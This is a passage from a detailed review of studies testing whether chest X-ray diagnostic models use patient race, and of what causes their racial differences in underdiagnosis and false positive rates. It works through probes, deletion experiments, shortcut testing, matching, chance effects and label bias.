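The controls also don't rule out that the ordinary disease model uses race, since its prediction layer could use race information regardless of where that information came from.

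### Training one network for race and disease

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race at once, with a separate prediction layer for each task on top of a shared representation. They reasoned that if race were informative about disease, the tasks should rely on similar features, and learning one should help with the other. But adding the sex and race tasks hardly changed disease detection. For effusions, the AUROC was 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR with or without them, and on CheXpert it fell from 0.87 to 0.86.

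The team took this as a sign that race may not be informative for detecting disease. They also considered another explanation, that an ordinary disease model might already recognize race so well that race labels add nothing. If so, a probe on the disease model should recognize race nearly as well as the combined network does, but its AUROC was about 0.17 lower on average.

However, the error rates changed more than the AUROC did. The following figures are for effusions in MIMIC-CXR, with the threshold set so that each model wrongly flagged 20% of all healthy patients.

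| | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model | 84% | 79% | 22% | 15% |
| Combined network | 86% | 74% | 23% | 11% |

Each group's AUROC was the same in both models. But the gap in sensitivity grew from 5 to 12 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals for Black patients' sensitivity didn't overlap (77–81% for the disease model, 71–76% for the combined network). So when the network had to encode race more strongly, its effusion scores for Black patients fell relative to those for White patients, as one would expect if the prediction layer used race.

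The result is only suggestive, because it comes from one network of each kind and the combined network learned to predict both sex and race. On CheXpert, the gap grew from 6 to 8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

### Inspecting the representation

A third test by Glocker and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a representation varies most across patients. If a disease model used race heavily, patients of different races might separate along the same direction as sick and healthy patients. The team plotted 1,000 patients from each racial group along the first four directions, using a test set resampled to equalize age and disease rates across the groups.

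In the disease model, the first direction separated patients by disease, and the plots showed no obvious pattern for race. In the combined network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Race and disease therefore seemed to occupy different parts of the representation.

A plot like this can easily miss race. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) examined six models that had learned to match X-rays with text. Plots of the two main directions showed no clear pattern for race in any of the models, but a probe with one hidden layer recognized race in all six, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80. Principal component analysis picks out the directions of largest variation, while the average differences between racial groups were small and spread over many of the representation's numbers.

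The scores also depended on the type of probe. For one model, Biovil, a linear probe scored 0.45, worse than guessing, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.70. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so a low score doesn't prove that race information is absent.

Glocker and colleagues' plots of the disease scores are more informative because they show the model's output rather than a summary of its representation. The distribution of effusion scores for Black patients was slightly shifted from that for White patients, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.00025). The model's use of race is only one possible cause of such a shift.

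Combining many tests of a model's representation doesn't show whether the model uses race to diagnose disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 shortcut detectors to representations of chest X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Six or seven flagged race in CheXpert, and five did in MIMIC-CXR. But three of the 13 also flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, three or four flagged race in CheXpert and two did in MIMIC-CXR. More fundamentally, the framework defines a shortcut as race information that remains in the representation among patients with the same disease label. That is a form of encoding, so even full agreement among the detectors wouldn't show that a diagnosis depends on race.

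### Comparing models that encode race to different degrees

If models use race, those that encode it more strongly should tend to have larger fairness gaps. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels, four patient attributes, six training methods, 12 training settings and three random starting points. They measured encoding with a linear probe. For disease labels, the fairness gap was the difference between Black and White patients in the share of people with the disease whom the model missed.

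The effusion models that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger racial gaps, with a correlation of R = 0.71 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). The team's four other correlations, for age, sex, and sex combined with race, range from 0.59 to 0.82. Yang and colleagues conclude that disease models use demographic shortcuts, but they acknowledge that a model may encode demographic information without using it.

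The result for race seems to rest on a small part of the large grid. A correlation of 0.71 with the reported *p*-value of 0.0000064 implies about 31 models, which would fit 12 settings with three starting points each, minus the models the team excluded for poor performance. If those models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.5 to 0.85. The true uncertainty is greater because models that share a setting aren't independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

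A bigger problem is that the training settings affect more than how the model encodes race. Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate, which determines how far each training step changes the weights, and the weight decay, which keeps the weights small. A setting that preserves more detail from the image could make race easier to recognize, along with age or the type of X-ray machine. If the model then used age or machine type, the racial gap could grow even though the model ignored race.

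The gap also depends on how many sick patients a model misses overall. Suppose sick Black patients score 0.2 standard deviations lower than sick White patients in two models. If the first model misses 5% of sick White patients and the second misses 30%, they miss about 7% and 37% of sick Black patients, respectively. The gap is about three times as large in the second model, although the difference in scores is the same. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds that maximized the F1 score, which doesn't hold the share of missed patients constant across models.

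The correlation is better evidence than a single probe because it links encoding to errors that matter to patients. But it can't show that reducing the encoding of race, with nothing else changed, would shrink the gap.

### Comparing a model with radiologists

In 2025, a different team led by Yuzhe Yang compared radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on the X-rays and written reports in MIMIC-CXR without any disease labels. CheXzero detects a disease by measuring whether an X-ray better fits a sentence stating that the patient has the disease or one stating the opposite.

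Yang and colleagues selected 480 X-rays with equal numbers from each group. A linear probe on CheXzero identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while the three radiologists did only slightly better than chance. The probe had an advantage because it learned from examples with race labels, while the radiologists got no training for the task. But even without a probe, the model did better than chance for most groups when the team compared the images with sentences stating a patient's race, though its scores were lower than the probe's.

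Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero's diagnoses with those of radiologists on a different set of images, the 666 X-rays in CheXpert's test set, whose correct labels also came from radiologists. CheXzero detected three findings about as well as the radiologists or better, but its gaps in missed disease between demographic groups were much larger than theirs. The team suggests that CheXzero's encoding of demographic information might explain this.

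This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. A model and a radiologist differ in far more than their ability to recognize race, including what they learned from and how readily they call an image positive. The *p*-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, also make the size of the racial gap look more certain than it is. If Black patients make up the same share of the test set as of CheXpert as a whole, the test set has only about 36 images from them, and fewer that show any one finding.

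Another experiment by the team comes closer to testing whether the model uses race. The team added the patient's demographic group to the sentences that CheXzero compares with the image. The gaps became smaller for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. The model's scores can evidently respond to demographic words, but this doesn't show what the model does with race information from the image.

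### Deleting the race signal

A more direct approach is to delete race information and measure how much worse the model gets at detecting disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR and six networks that had not trained on that dataset. They tested 24 patient characteristics this way, including race, sex, age and 20 other diagnoses, and measured the effect on detecting ten findings.

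For each characteristic, the procedure had four steps:

1. The team trained a linear classifier to detect a finding from the frozen representation, and measured its AUROC.
2. It used linear regression to predict each number in the representation from the characteristic. For race, which had only two values here (Black or White), this mainly measures the average difference between the groups.
3. It subtracted the predicted part from every patient's representation.
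4. It trained a new classifier on what was left, and measured how far the AUROC had fallen.

The table shows the average results for four characteristics.

| Characteristic | AUROC for predicting it | Drop in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 0.78 | 0.015 |

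Race was easier to recognize than heart failure, but removing it reduced the classifier's performance only a twelfth as much. How closely a characteristic was associated with the finding in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in these drops, and how strongly it was encoded explained less than one additional percentage point. Heart failure causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, which are among the ten findings or closely related to them, so it is unsurprising that a classifier for those findings needs the features that encode heart failure.

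These results are strong evidence that how strongly a classifier encodes information is a poor guide to how much it needs that information, but they are weaker evidence that disease models don't use race.

One reason is that the average covers ten findings, and Kim and colleagues note that race was associated mainly with a few of them. If two findings accounted for the whole effect, the drop would be 0.0075 for each.

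The team also trained a new classifier after each deletion. A new classifier can often replace a deleted feature with a similar one, so a small drop in performance shows that race information is dispensable, but the original classifier may still have used it.

The procedure also removes only the linear part of the signal. Afterward, a small neural network could still recognize race with an AUROC of 0.91. A linear disease classifier can't make full use of what remains, but a more complex model could. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test for five characteristics with a nonlinear removal method. Race and sex again mattered least, but heart failure now mattered about five times as much as they did, rather than twelve or more. The study also tested only frozen networks, while developers often retrain the whole network for a new task.

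### What a drop in AUROC can miss

Even if Kim and colleagues had removed every trace of race, AUROC might not have revealed its effect on decisions at a threshold.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are White and 20% are Black, and that 27% of the White patients and 16% of the Black patients have an effusion. A model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well in each group, with an AUROC of 0.89, and its scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Its threshold wrongly flags 20% of healthy White patients. Suppose the model also recognizes race and lowers every Black patient's score by a fixed amount.

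| Amount subtracted (standard deviations) | Overall AUROC | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8900 | 81% | 81% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 0.8915 | 81% | 77% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.38 | 0.8924 | 81% | 70% | 20% | 11% |

The last row shows the adjustment an ideal model would make if it treated the recorded difference in prevalence as accurate. Removing race information from that model would lower its overall AUROC by only 0.0024, but the model would miss about 120 fewer of every 1,000 Black patients with effusions. With the smaller adjustment, removing race information would lower AUROC by 0.0015, the same as the average drop Kim and colleagues found for race, and the model would miss about 43 fewer of every 1,000.

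The overall AUROC barely changes because the adjustment affects only comparisons between a White and a Black patient, and its effects partly cancel. Healthy Black patients more often rank below sick White patients, which is correct, but sick Black patients also more often rank below healthy White patients, which is not.

A drop of 0.0015 is therefore compatible both with no use of race and with a dependence on race large enough to matter to patients. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy at a threshold, and the ranking of the characteristics stayed the same. But this measure also pools all patients, and in the example the larger adjustment changes it only from 0.56 to 0.57.

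Real models show the pattern in the table's last two rows. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found that the racial group with the lowest false positive rate tended to have the lowest sensitivity. The use of race could cause this pattern, but so could other factors.

Askari and Golnari erased the linear information about race, sex and age from CheXpert representations, trained new classifiers on the result, and measured underdiagnosis at a decision threshold. With the BiomedCLIP network, the difference in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percentage points, while the AUROC fell by about 0.02. With the RAD-DINO network, the difference fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

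Neither result settles whether the models use race. The confidence interval for the BiomedCLIP change includes zero, and the experiment removed age along with race. Black patients in CheXpert are younger on average, and in the same experiment the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points. Removing age could therefore have narrowed the racial gap.

### Changing the encoding on purpose

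Brown and colleagues developed a method called shortcut testing that avoids several of these problems. They vary how strongly a disease model encodes an attribute and measure how the model's fairness changes.

The model has two prediction layers on one backbone, one for the disease and one for the attribute. During training, the attribute layer sends back a signal that adjusts the backbone's weights to make the attribute easier to predict. Brown and colleagues multiplied this signal by a chosen number. A large positive number strengthens the encoding, zero leaves an ordinary disease model, and a negative number reverses the signal, so the backbone learns to make the attribute harder to predict. They tried 25 numbers, with five random starting points for each.

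After training, the team measured each model's encoding of the attribute with a probe and calculated its fairness gap. If the gap grew systematically with the encoding, they concluded that the model had learned a shortcut. They counted use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it affected fairness without considerably improving performance.

They first checked the method on age and effusions, using a public chest X-ray collection from the US National Institutes of Health. In the original data, patients with effusions were about three years older than those without, and the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was weak (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). The correlation rose to 0.67 when the data were altered to widen the age difference to 11 years, and was not significant when the two groups had similar ages. The method therefore responded to changes in the data as it should.

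It also found that age encoding was probably not the main cause of the fairness gap in a model for skin diseases. The model encoded age strongly and was much worse at detecting acne in older patients. Patients with acne were almost 19 years younger on average than the others, so the model might have been using age as a shortcut. But changing the encoding didn't change the fairness gap significantly.

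Brown and colleagues trained models to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays from Black and White patients. Across 123 models, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. They measured fairness with equalized odds, which can detect a shift that AUROC would miss. Some models were fairer than the ordinary model and detected the disease equally well, so the unfair models weren't gaining accuracy from race.

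This is the best evidence that a disease model can use race as a shortcut. In the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, the encoding of race varied as a side effect of settings chosen for other reasons. Here, the researchers changed it on purpose, so an unrelated factor is much less likely to explain the result.

Weakening the encoding of race can also damage features that race and disease share, such as the outline of the chest, and that damage alone could change the error rates. Brown and colleagues point out that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its size. The test is also unreliable if the encoding varies too little or if one group is small, as Black patients are in CheXpert.

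Another difficulty is that many of the models encoded race more strongly than an ordinary disease model would. The correlation could be positive even if only those models used race. The result shows that unfairness can depend on race encoding in such models, but leaves some doubt about how much it does in ordinary ones.

### How the results fit together

The small effect that Kim and colleagues found is compatible with the shortcut that Brown and colleagues detected, because the two findings concern different outcomes. Race can add almost nothing to a model's ranking of patients and still shift one group's scores enough to change who is flagged. Consistent with this, the combined network that Glocker and colleagues trained kept the same AUROC but had lower sensitivity for Black patients.

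There is evidence that some chest X-ray models use race, most clearly for detecting an enlarged heart in CheXpert. This doesn't extend to disease models in general, since the acne result shows that strong encoding and unequal error rates can occur together without a detectable shortcut. For most findings, nobody has run a test that could determine whether models use race.

The deletion experiments all replaced the original prediction layer, so they show how well a new classifier can do without race, not how the original one used it. A better test would keep the original layer and remove the average difference in the representation between Black and White patients with the same diagnosis. Researchers could count how many patients in each group cross the hospital's threshold as a result. This would measure how much decisions depend on features that differ between the groups, although it would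 require accurate diagnoses.

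## What produces the differences in error between racial groups

Few researchers have tested directly whether a disease model uses race, but many have measured how its errors differ between racial groups. Researchers have disputed the cause of these differences since December 2021, when Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that chest X-ray models were more likely to miss disease in historically underserved groups.

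### The underdiagnosis study

The team trained DenseNet-121 networks separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 (from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health), and then on all three combined, a set of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. For each set, they trained five networks from different random starting points and averaged the results. They then applied the decision threshold with the best F1 score to all patients and measured how often sick patients in each group got the result "no finding".

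The results for race and insurance come only from MIMIC-CXR, and about 100,000 of its X-rays had no record of either. The networks underdiagnosed Black and Hispanic patients more often than White patients, women more often than men, and patients under 20 more often than older ones. Patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, also had a higher rate of underdiagnosis. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the networks underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than White women. The results for age and sex were similar on CheXpert and the combined set. On ChestX-ray14, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though its test set had few patients that old.

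Glocker and colleagues trained the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR, and their results give an idea of the size of the racial gap:

| "No finding" model, MIMIC-CXR | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients classified as healthy | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Healthy patients classified as sick | 25% | 26% | 20% |

The network misses disease more often in Black patients but gives them false positives less often. If it were simply less accurate for them, both errors would be more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same inverse pattern and concluded that the networks selectively underdiagnose underserved patients. Yang and colleagues later found it in CheXzero, the model trained on written reports without disease labels. CheXzero's underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points, so age may matter more than race.

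The table also implies that about 39% of the White patients and 36% of the Black patients whom the network cleared were sick, according to the test set's records. Sick Black patients were more likely than sick White patients to be missed, but cleared Black patients were slightly more likely to be healthy, because a smaller share of Black patients had a recorded disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe a similar reversal for women and younger patients. They still consider equal underdiagnosis rates desirable when prevalence differs, because a missed patient is no better off if the disease is rare in their group.

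### The objections

Two critical letters appeared in the same journal in 2022. In one, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker argue that the experiment can't distinguish a biased model from a biased dataset. They don't claim that the models are fair.

Bernhardt and colleagues describe three ways in which groups in a dataset can differ. Two of them, prevalence shift and annotation shift, match the prevalence and annotation disparities described earlier. The third, population shift, is a difference in characteristics such as age. Researchers can correct for population and prevalence shifts by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds, because the same signs still indicate the same disease in everyone. That isn't true when labels are wrong more often in one group, and Bernhardt and colleagues think relabeling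 the images may be the only effective remedy in that case.

Their figures from CheXpert show that population and prevalence shifts can occur together. Among women over 40, 7% of images from White patients were labeled "no finding", compared with 9% for both Asian and Black patients. Among women under 40, the figures were 15% for White patients, 14% for Asian patients and 21% for Black patients. They argue that a single threshold should be expected to produce unequal error rates given such differences.

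Prevalence can't change these rates by itself. The underdiagnosis rate counts only sick patients, so removing half of them at random wouldn't change it. Prevalence matters because other things vary with it, such as the mix of diseases among sick patients. Among the MIMIC-CXR test images with some finding, about 38% of those from White patients show a pleural effusion, compared with 26% of those from Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusions were less common among the patients their networks missed than among sick patients in general, while lung lesions were more common. A network could therefore miss a larger share of sick Black patients even if it detected each disease equally well in both groups.

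In Lotfinia and colleagues' summary, the other letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, makes the related argument that researchers must account for confounding factors before they attribute a difference to group membership.

The original team replied in the journal. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news item in the magazine *The Pathologist*, they agreed with several points, including prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to assign the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before anyone uses such models in the clinic. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the gap shows than about whether it exists.

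### Matching the patients

Glocker and colleagues tested how much of the gap comes from the make-up of the test set. They drew images at random from the original test sets, using some more than once, to build new test sets in which the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. They kept the same networks and again used a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 20% across all patients.

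| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sick patients classified as "no finding"** | | | |
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, matched | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, matched | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| **Effusions detected** | | | |
| CheXpert, original | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| CheXpert, matched | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 84% | 84% | 79% |
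| MIMIC-CXR, matched | 85% | 82% | 80% |

For "no finding", matching removed the racial gap on CheXpert and reduced the gap between Black and White patients on MIMIC-CXR from six points to one. For effusions, matching hardly changed the gap between these groups on either dataset.

This supports the critics on the "no finding" label, which the original study examined. Differences in age and recorded disease seem to explain most of that gap, so it is poor evidence that the networks respond to race itself. But the gap can still harm patients. A network that misses more disease in Black patients because they are younger still misses it, and the hospital's actual patients face the rates from before matching, 25% and 19%.

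Label errors, differences in the stage of illness, or the network's use of race could still explain the remaining effusion gap. On CheXpert, even after matching, the network was also slightly worse at distinguishing patients with effusions from those without among Black patients, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Black, 0.87 for White and 0.88 for Asian patients. Glocker and colleagues conclude that it is worse at detecting effusions in Black patients.

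The confidence intervals make this result look more certain than it is. On CheXpert, the interval for Black patients' sensitivity narrowed from 68–74% to 71–73% after matching. Matching reuses images of the same patients and adds no new ones, so it can't have made the data that much more informative.

In another experiment, the team tested each network on the other hospital's patients. If a network had learned its unequal treatment from one hospital's records, the gap might change at the other, but it stayed much the same. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR had an underdiagnosis rate of 25% whether the network was trained on records from Boston or Stanford. The team took this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets, rather than bias in the networks, causes the gaps. But the experiment can't separate these explanations well, because Black patients have more "no finding" labels and fewer recorded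 effusions in both hospitals' records, so a network could learn to give them lower disease scores at either hospital.

### Views and ages

The way a hospital takes an X-ray can also produce a racial gap in error. Patients who can stand usually get a posteroanterior view, in which the beam passes from back to front. Those too ill to stand are often X-rayed at the bedside with a portable machine, which gives an anteroposterior view, with the beam passing from front to back. Portable anteroposterior views made up 60.5% of the images in the MIMIC-CXR sample that Kim and colleagues used.

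Suppose a network has learned that bedside images usually show sick people, and therefore misses 10% of sick patients on bedside images and 30% on standing ones. If 70% of sick White patients and 50% of sick Black patients have bedside images, the network will miss 16% of the sick White patients and 20% of the sick Black patients, even if its miss rate for each type of image is the same for both groups. Setting a separate threshold for each type of image, so that the network misses the same share of sick patients on both, would close this gap.

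William Lotter, whose 2024 study found that acquisition settings influence race recognition, tried setting a separate threshold for each view on real images. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, this reduced a difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups, which is evidence that part of the gap came from how the views and the threshold interacted. The gap didn't disappear, so the result doesn't show that the view explains all of it.

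Lotfinia and colleagues examined views and ages across many more models, 117 in all. They fitted a simple classifier for each combination of nine public image networks and 13 findings. Each model had a single threshold, set to detect 80% of the positive images in a validation set. When the team compared racial groups within each of two hospitals and averaged the results, the difference in false positive rates was significant in 114 models. It remained significant in 102 models when the team compared only images with the same view, in 103 when it compared only patients in the same age band, and in 88 when it did both. Some of that decline is probably due to the smaller groups, in which real differences are harder to detect. View and age therefore don't explain most of these gaps.

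Age does explain many of the differences in error between insurance groups. Differences in false positive rates between patients with Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance were significant in 116 models within hospitals, but in only 18 once the team compared patients of similar age. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 or older, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left it out of their comparison. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether models treat Medicaid patients worse than privately insured patients of the same age.

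### Equal ranking, unequal error rates

Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 models and found no significant racial difference in AUROC within either hospital, although many of the models had significantly different false positive rates between racial groups.

Two overlapping bell curves, drawn on an axis running from low to high scores, show how both can be true. The left curve represents healthy White patients, and the right curve represents White patients with an effusion. A vertical line marks the threshold. The share of the area under the healthy curve to the right of the line is the false positive rate, and the same share for the effusion curve is the sensitivity.

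If the same two curves for Black patients are both shifted left by the same distance, they overlap as much as before, so the model separates sick from healthy Black patients just as well and the AUROC doesn't change. But less of each curve now lies to the right of the line, so the model gives fewer false alarms to healthy Black patients and misses more of the sick ones.

The effusion network that Glocker and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR closely fits this pattern. Its false positive rates (22% and 15%) correspond to healthy curves 0.26 standard deviations apart, and its sensitivities (84% and 79%) correspond to sick curves 0.19 standard deviations apart in the same direction. A single shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation therefore nearly explains both gaps. Curves in these positions would give AUROCs of about 0.89 and 0.90, close to the network's actual values.

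This also explains the inverse pattern in the underdiagnosis study. When one kind of error becomes more common and the other less common, the scores have probably shifted relative to the threshold. Glocker and colleagues write that such models perform differently in the groups rather than better or worse. That is true of how the models rank patients, but a sick patient who scores below the threshold still goes undetected.

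At the Boston hospital, the shift mostly disadvantaged Hispanic patients. They had the lowest false positive rate in 89 of the 117 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61, while White patients had the highest false positive rate in 75. Among patients under 40, the median model detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% of those in White patients. At Stanford, where the team had no Hispanic group to compare, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69.

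These figures point in the same direction as the underdiagnosis study, but they are less certain for missed disease than for false alarms. No model showed a significant racial difference in sensitivity within either hospital. Sensitivity is calculated only from images that show the finding, which are usually the minority, so these data are least precise for missed disease, the most important error.

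The cause of the shift is harder to identify. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more image networks themselves, some on equal numbers of images from each racial group. The median difference in false positive rates was 0.096 for models built on the balanced networks, 0.089 for models built on the ordinary ones and 0.093 for models built on a network with random weights. Unequal representation in the image network's training data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Race could still be involved, because the probes described earlier showed that even a network with random weights encodes some race information, which the classifier fitted on top can use.

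Pooling patients from different hospitals can create a racial gap in error. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their test patients, racial differences in AUROC were significant in 40 of the 117 models, although none had been significant within a single hospital. All the Hispanic patients in the test set came from Boston, and about three-quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so comparing these groups in the pooled data partly means comparing the two hospitals.

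### When chance looks like a gap

Kim and colleagues seem to contradict the result that AUROC hardly differs by race. They tested nine networks on ten findings in MIMIC-CXR and calculated the AUROC separately for White, Black, Asian and all other patients. For each of the 90 combinations of network and finding, they subtracted the lowest group's AUROC from the highest. The average gap was 0.069, which would be large if it reflected a real difference in performance.

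But the average AUROCs of the four groups were nearly equal, between 0.752 and 0.767. If the same group had come last for every finding and network, its average would have been about 0.07 below the highest, so different groups must have come last in different cases.

Chance alone can produce much of the measured difference between racial groups. A model's measured AUROC in a group depends on which patients happen to be in the test set, so it differs somewhat from the true value. The gap between the best and worst groups reflects the largest errors in opposite directions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the measurements are identical. If four groups have the same true AUROC and each measurement has a standard error of *s*, the expected gap is about 2.06*s*, or 0.06 when *s* = 0.03.

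The study's standard errors could easily be this large for small groups. The finding with the fewest usable labels had 12,448, and about 1,900 of those (15%) would be in the test set. At the hospital's usual racial proportions, roughly 60 to 75 of these images would come from Asian patients. With 70 images, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.06.

Lotfinia and colleagues estimated the role of chance by redrawing their test patients at random 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together. In each draw, they measured the change in each group's AUROC from its value in the original test set. The gap between the largest and smallest changes shows how large a gap in AUROC chance would produce if the groups were equal.

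| Median racial gap | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | 0.060 | 0.046 |
| AUROC, CheXpert | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| False positive rate, MIMIC-CXR | 0.118 | 0.038 |
| False positive rate, CheXpert | 0.059 | 0.029 |

The AUROC gap on MIMIC-CXR is close to the 0.069 that Kim and colleagues found at the same hospital, and most of it is due to chance. The gaps in false positive rate are two to three times as large as chance would produce. Kim and colleagues also found larger gaps at the threshold than in AUROC, so the two studies' findings are more alike than their headline figures.

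Kim and colleagues acknowledge that measurement error in the smaller groups contributes to their AUROC gap, but they call the gaps robust because every confidence interval excludes zero. The interval for the racial gap of 0.069 runs from 0.027 to 0.183. However, an interval for a quantity that can't be negative will almost always exclude zero, even if the groups are truly equal. Chance would also explain why the gap hardly changed, from 0.071 to 0.070, when they removed linear race information from six of the networks.

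Treating each image as independent can also make chance differences between groups look significant, because many patients have several X-rays, which tend to resemble one another. Lotfinia and colleagues assigned race to patients at random, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A test that treated each image as independent found 52% of the differences in false positive rate significant, compared with the expected 5% for a test that kept each patient's images together.

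These results don't prove that AUROC is equal across racial groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the gap for a typical model had to exceed 0.08 to count as significant. To check the test's sensitivity, the team added random noise to the smallest group's scores, which made the model worse for that group. When the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.042, the test detected it only 25% of the time. At 0.078, it did so 64% of the time. Very large AUROC gaps are therefore unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

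### What biased labels can hide

All of these analyses use labels taken from radiologists' reports, so a model that repeats the radiologists' mistakes is scored as correct. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that a fair model can look unfair because it contradicts the mistaken labels. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't help, because the training and test labels then contain the same kinds of mistakes.

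Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 300 are sick. Radiologists record all 300 cases in group A but only 200 in group B. One model reproduces the records perfectly, and another detects every sick patient.

| | Model that reproduces the records | Model that detects every sick patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity according to the records, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
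| False positive rate according to the records, A and B | 0% and 0% | 0% and 12.5% |
| True sensitivity, A and B | 100% and 67% | 100% and 100% |

Judged against the records, the first model appears perfectly fair, although it misses a third of the sick patients in group B. The second model appears to raise 100 false alarms in group B, but all 100 patients are sick.

More sophisticated analysis doesn't solve the problem. Resampling would match the groups on recorded prevalence (30% in group A and 20% in group B), but the 100 missed patients would still count as healthy. The first model would have a perfect AUROC in both groups. Testing at another hospital would reveal the error only if radiologists there made different mistakes. Thresholds for each view would be set and judged against the same records. A significance test can only show whether a difference in those records is larger than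 expected by chance.

If radiologists missed more disease in Black patients and the models were accurate, the models would seem to raise more false alarms for Black patients. The effusion networks trained by Glocker and colleagues raised fewer false alarms for these patients, so the effusion gap can't come from missed diagnoses making accurate networks look biased. If radiologists do miss more effusions in Black patients, the true gap is probably wider than the measured one, because networks trained on their reports learn to treat the missed cases as healthy.

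Other label errors can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the labeling software wrongly records a disease for 10% of healthy patients in every racial group. In MIMIC-CXR, 29% of White patients' images and 38% of Black patients' images are labeled "no finding". About 4.5% of the White patients recorded as sick would then be healthy, compared with 6.8% of the Black patients. A perfect model would classify all of them as healthy, so it would appear to underdiagnose Black patients more often. Matching the groups on prevalence would remove this false gap, which may be one reason why matching worked so well for "no finding".

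Nobody knows how large either kind of error is. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors underdiagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways, more often in Black patients than in White patients. That evidence doesn't show that radiologists overlook more on Black patients' X-rays. The team also noted in 2021 that nobody had examined whether the labeling software works equally well for all groups. Bernhardt and colleagues add that the software's F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76 against radiologists' annotations, so even random errors could matter in small groups.

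Radiologists who reread the images without knowing the patients' race would correct mistakes by the software and oversights in the original reports. They would not find disease that radiologists in general miss on X-rays. Detecting it would require other evidence, such as CT scans taken soon afterward or the later course of the patients' illness.

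## How race is removed from a model, and the limits of removal in theory

To keep a disease model from depending on race, developers can try to remove race information by changing the images, the sample of patients the model learns from, or the representation it computes. None of these methods reliably removes all of the information, and complete removal would make perfect diagnosis impossible whenever the disease is more common in one group than another.

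### Changing the images or the sample

Cropping an image discards part of it, and filtering discards some of its detail. Augmentation changes the images at random during training so that the network can't rely on whatever varies. This can hide race only if it varies the cue that reveals race, and nobody knows what that cue is. When Yang and colleagues trained their models, they flipped images left to right, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and cropped them to a random size, and the models still encoded race. Stronger changes seem unlikely to do much better, because Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still recognize race after heavier masking and blurring.

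Changing the sample can make race useless for predicting the label. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of scans from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients show an effusion. Developers could count each Black patient's scan with an effusion about 1.5 times and each one without an effusion 0.9 times, with small adjustments for White patients. Effusions would then be equally common in both groups, at 25%, and race alone would no longer predict the label. Two of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested are variations on this idea. ReSample rebalances the groups, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the group on which the model currently performs worst.

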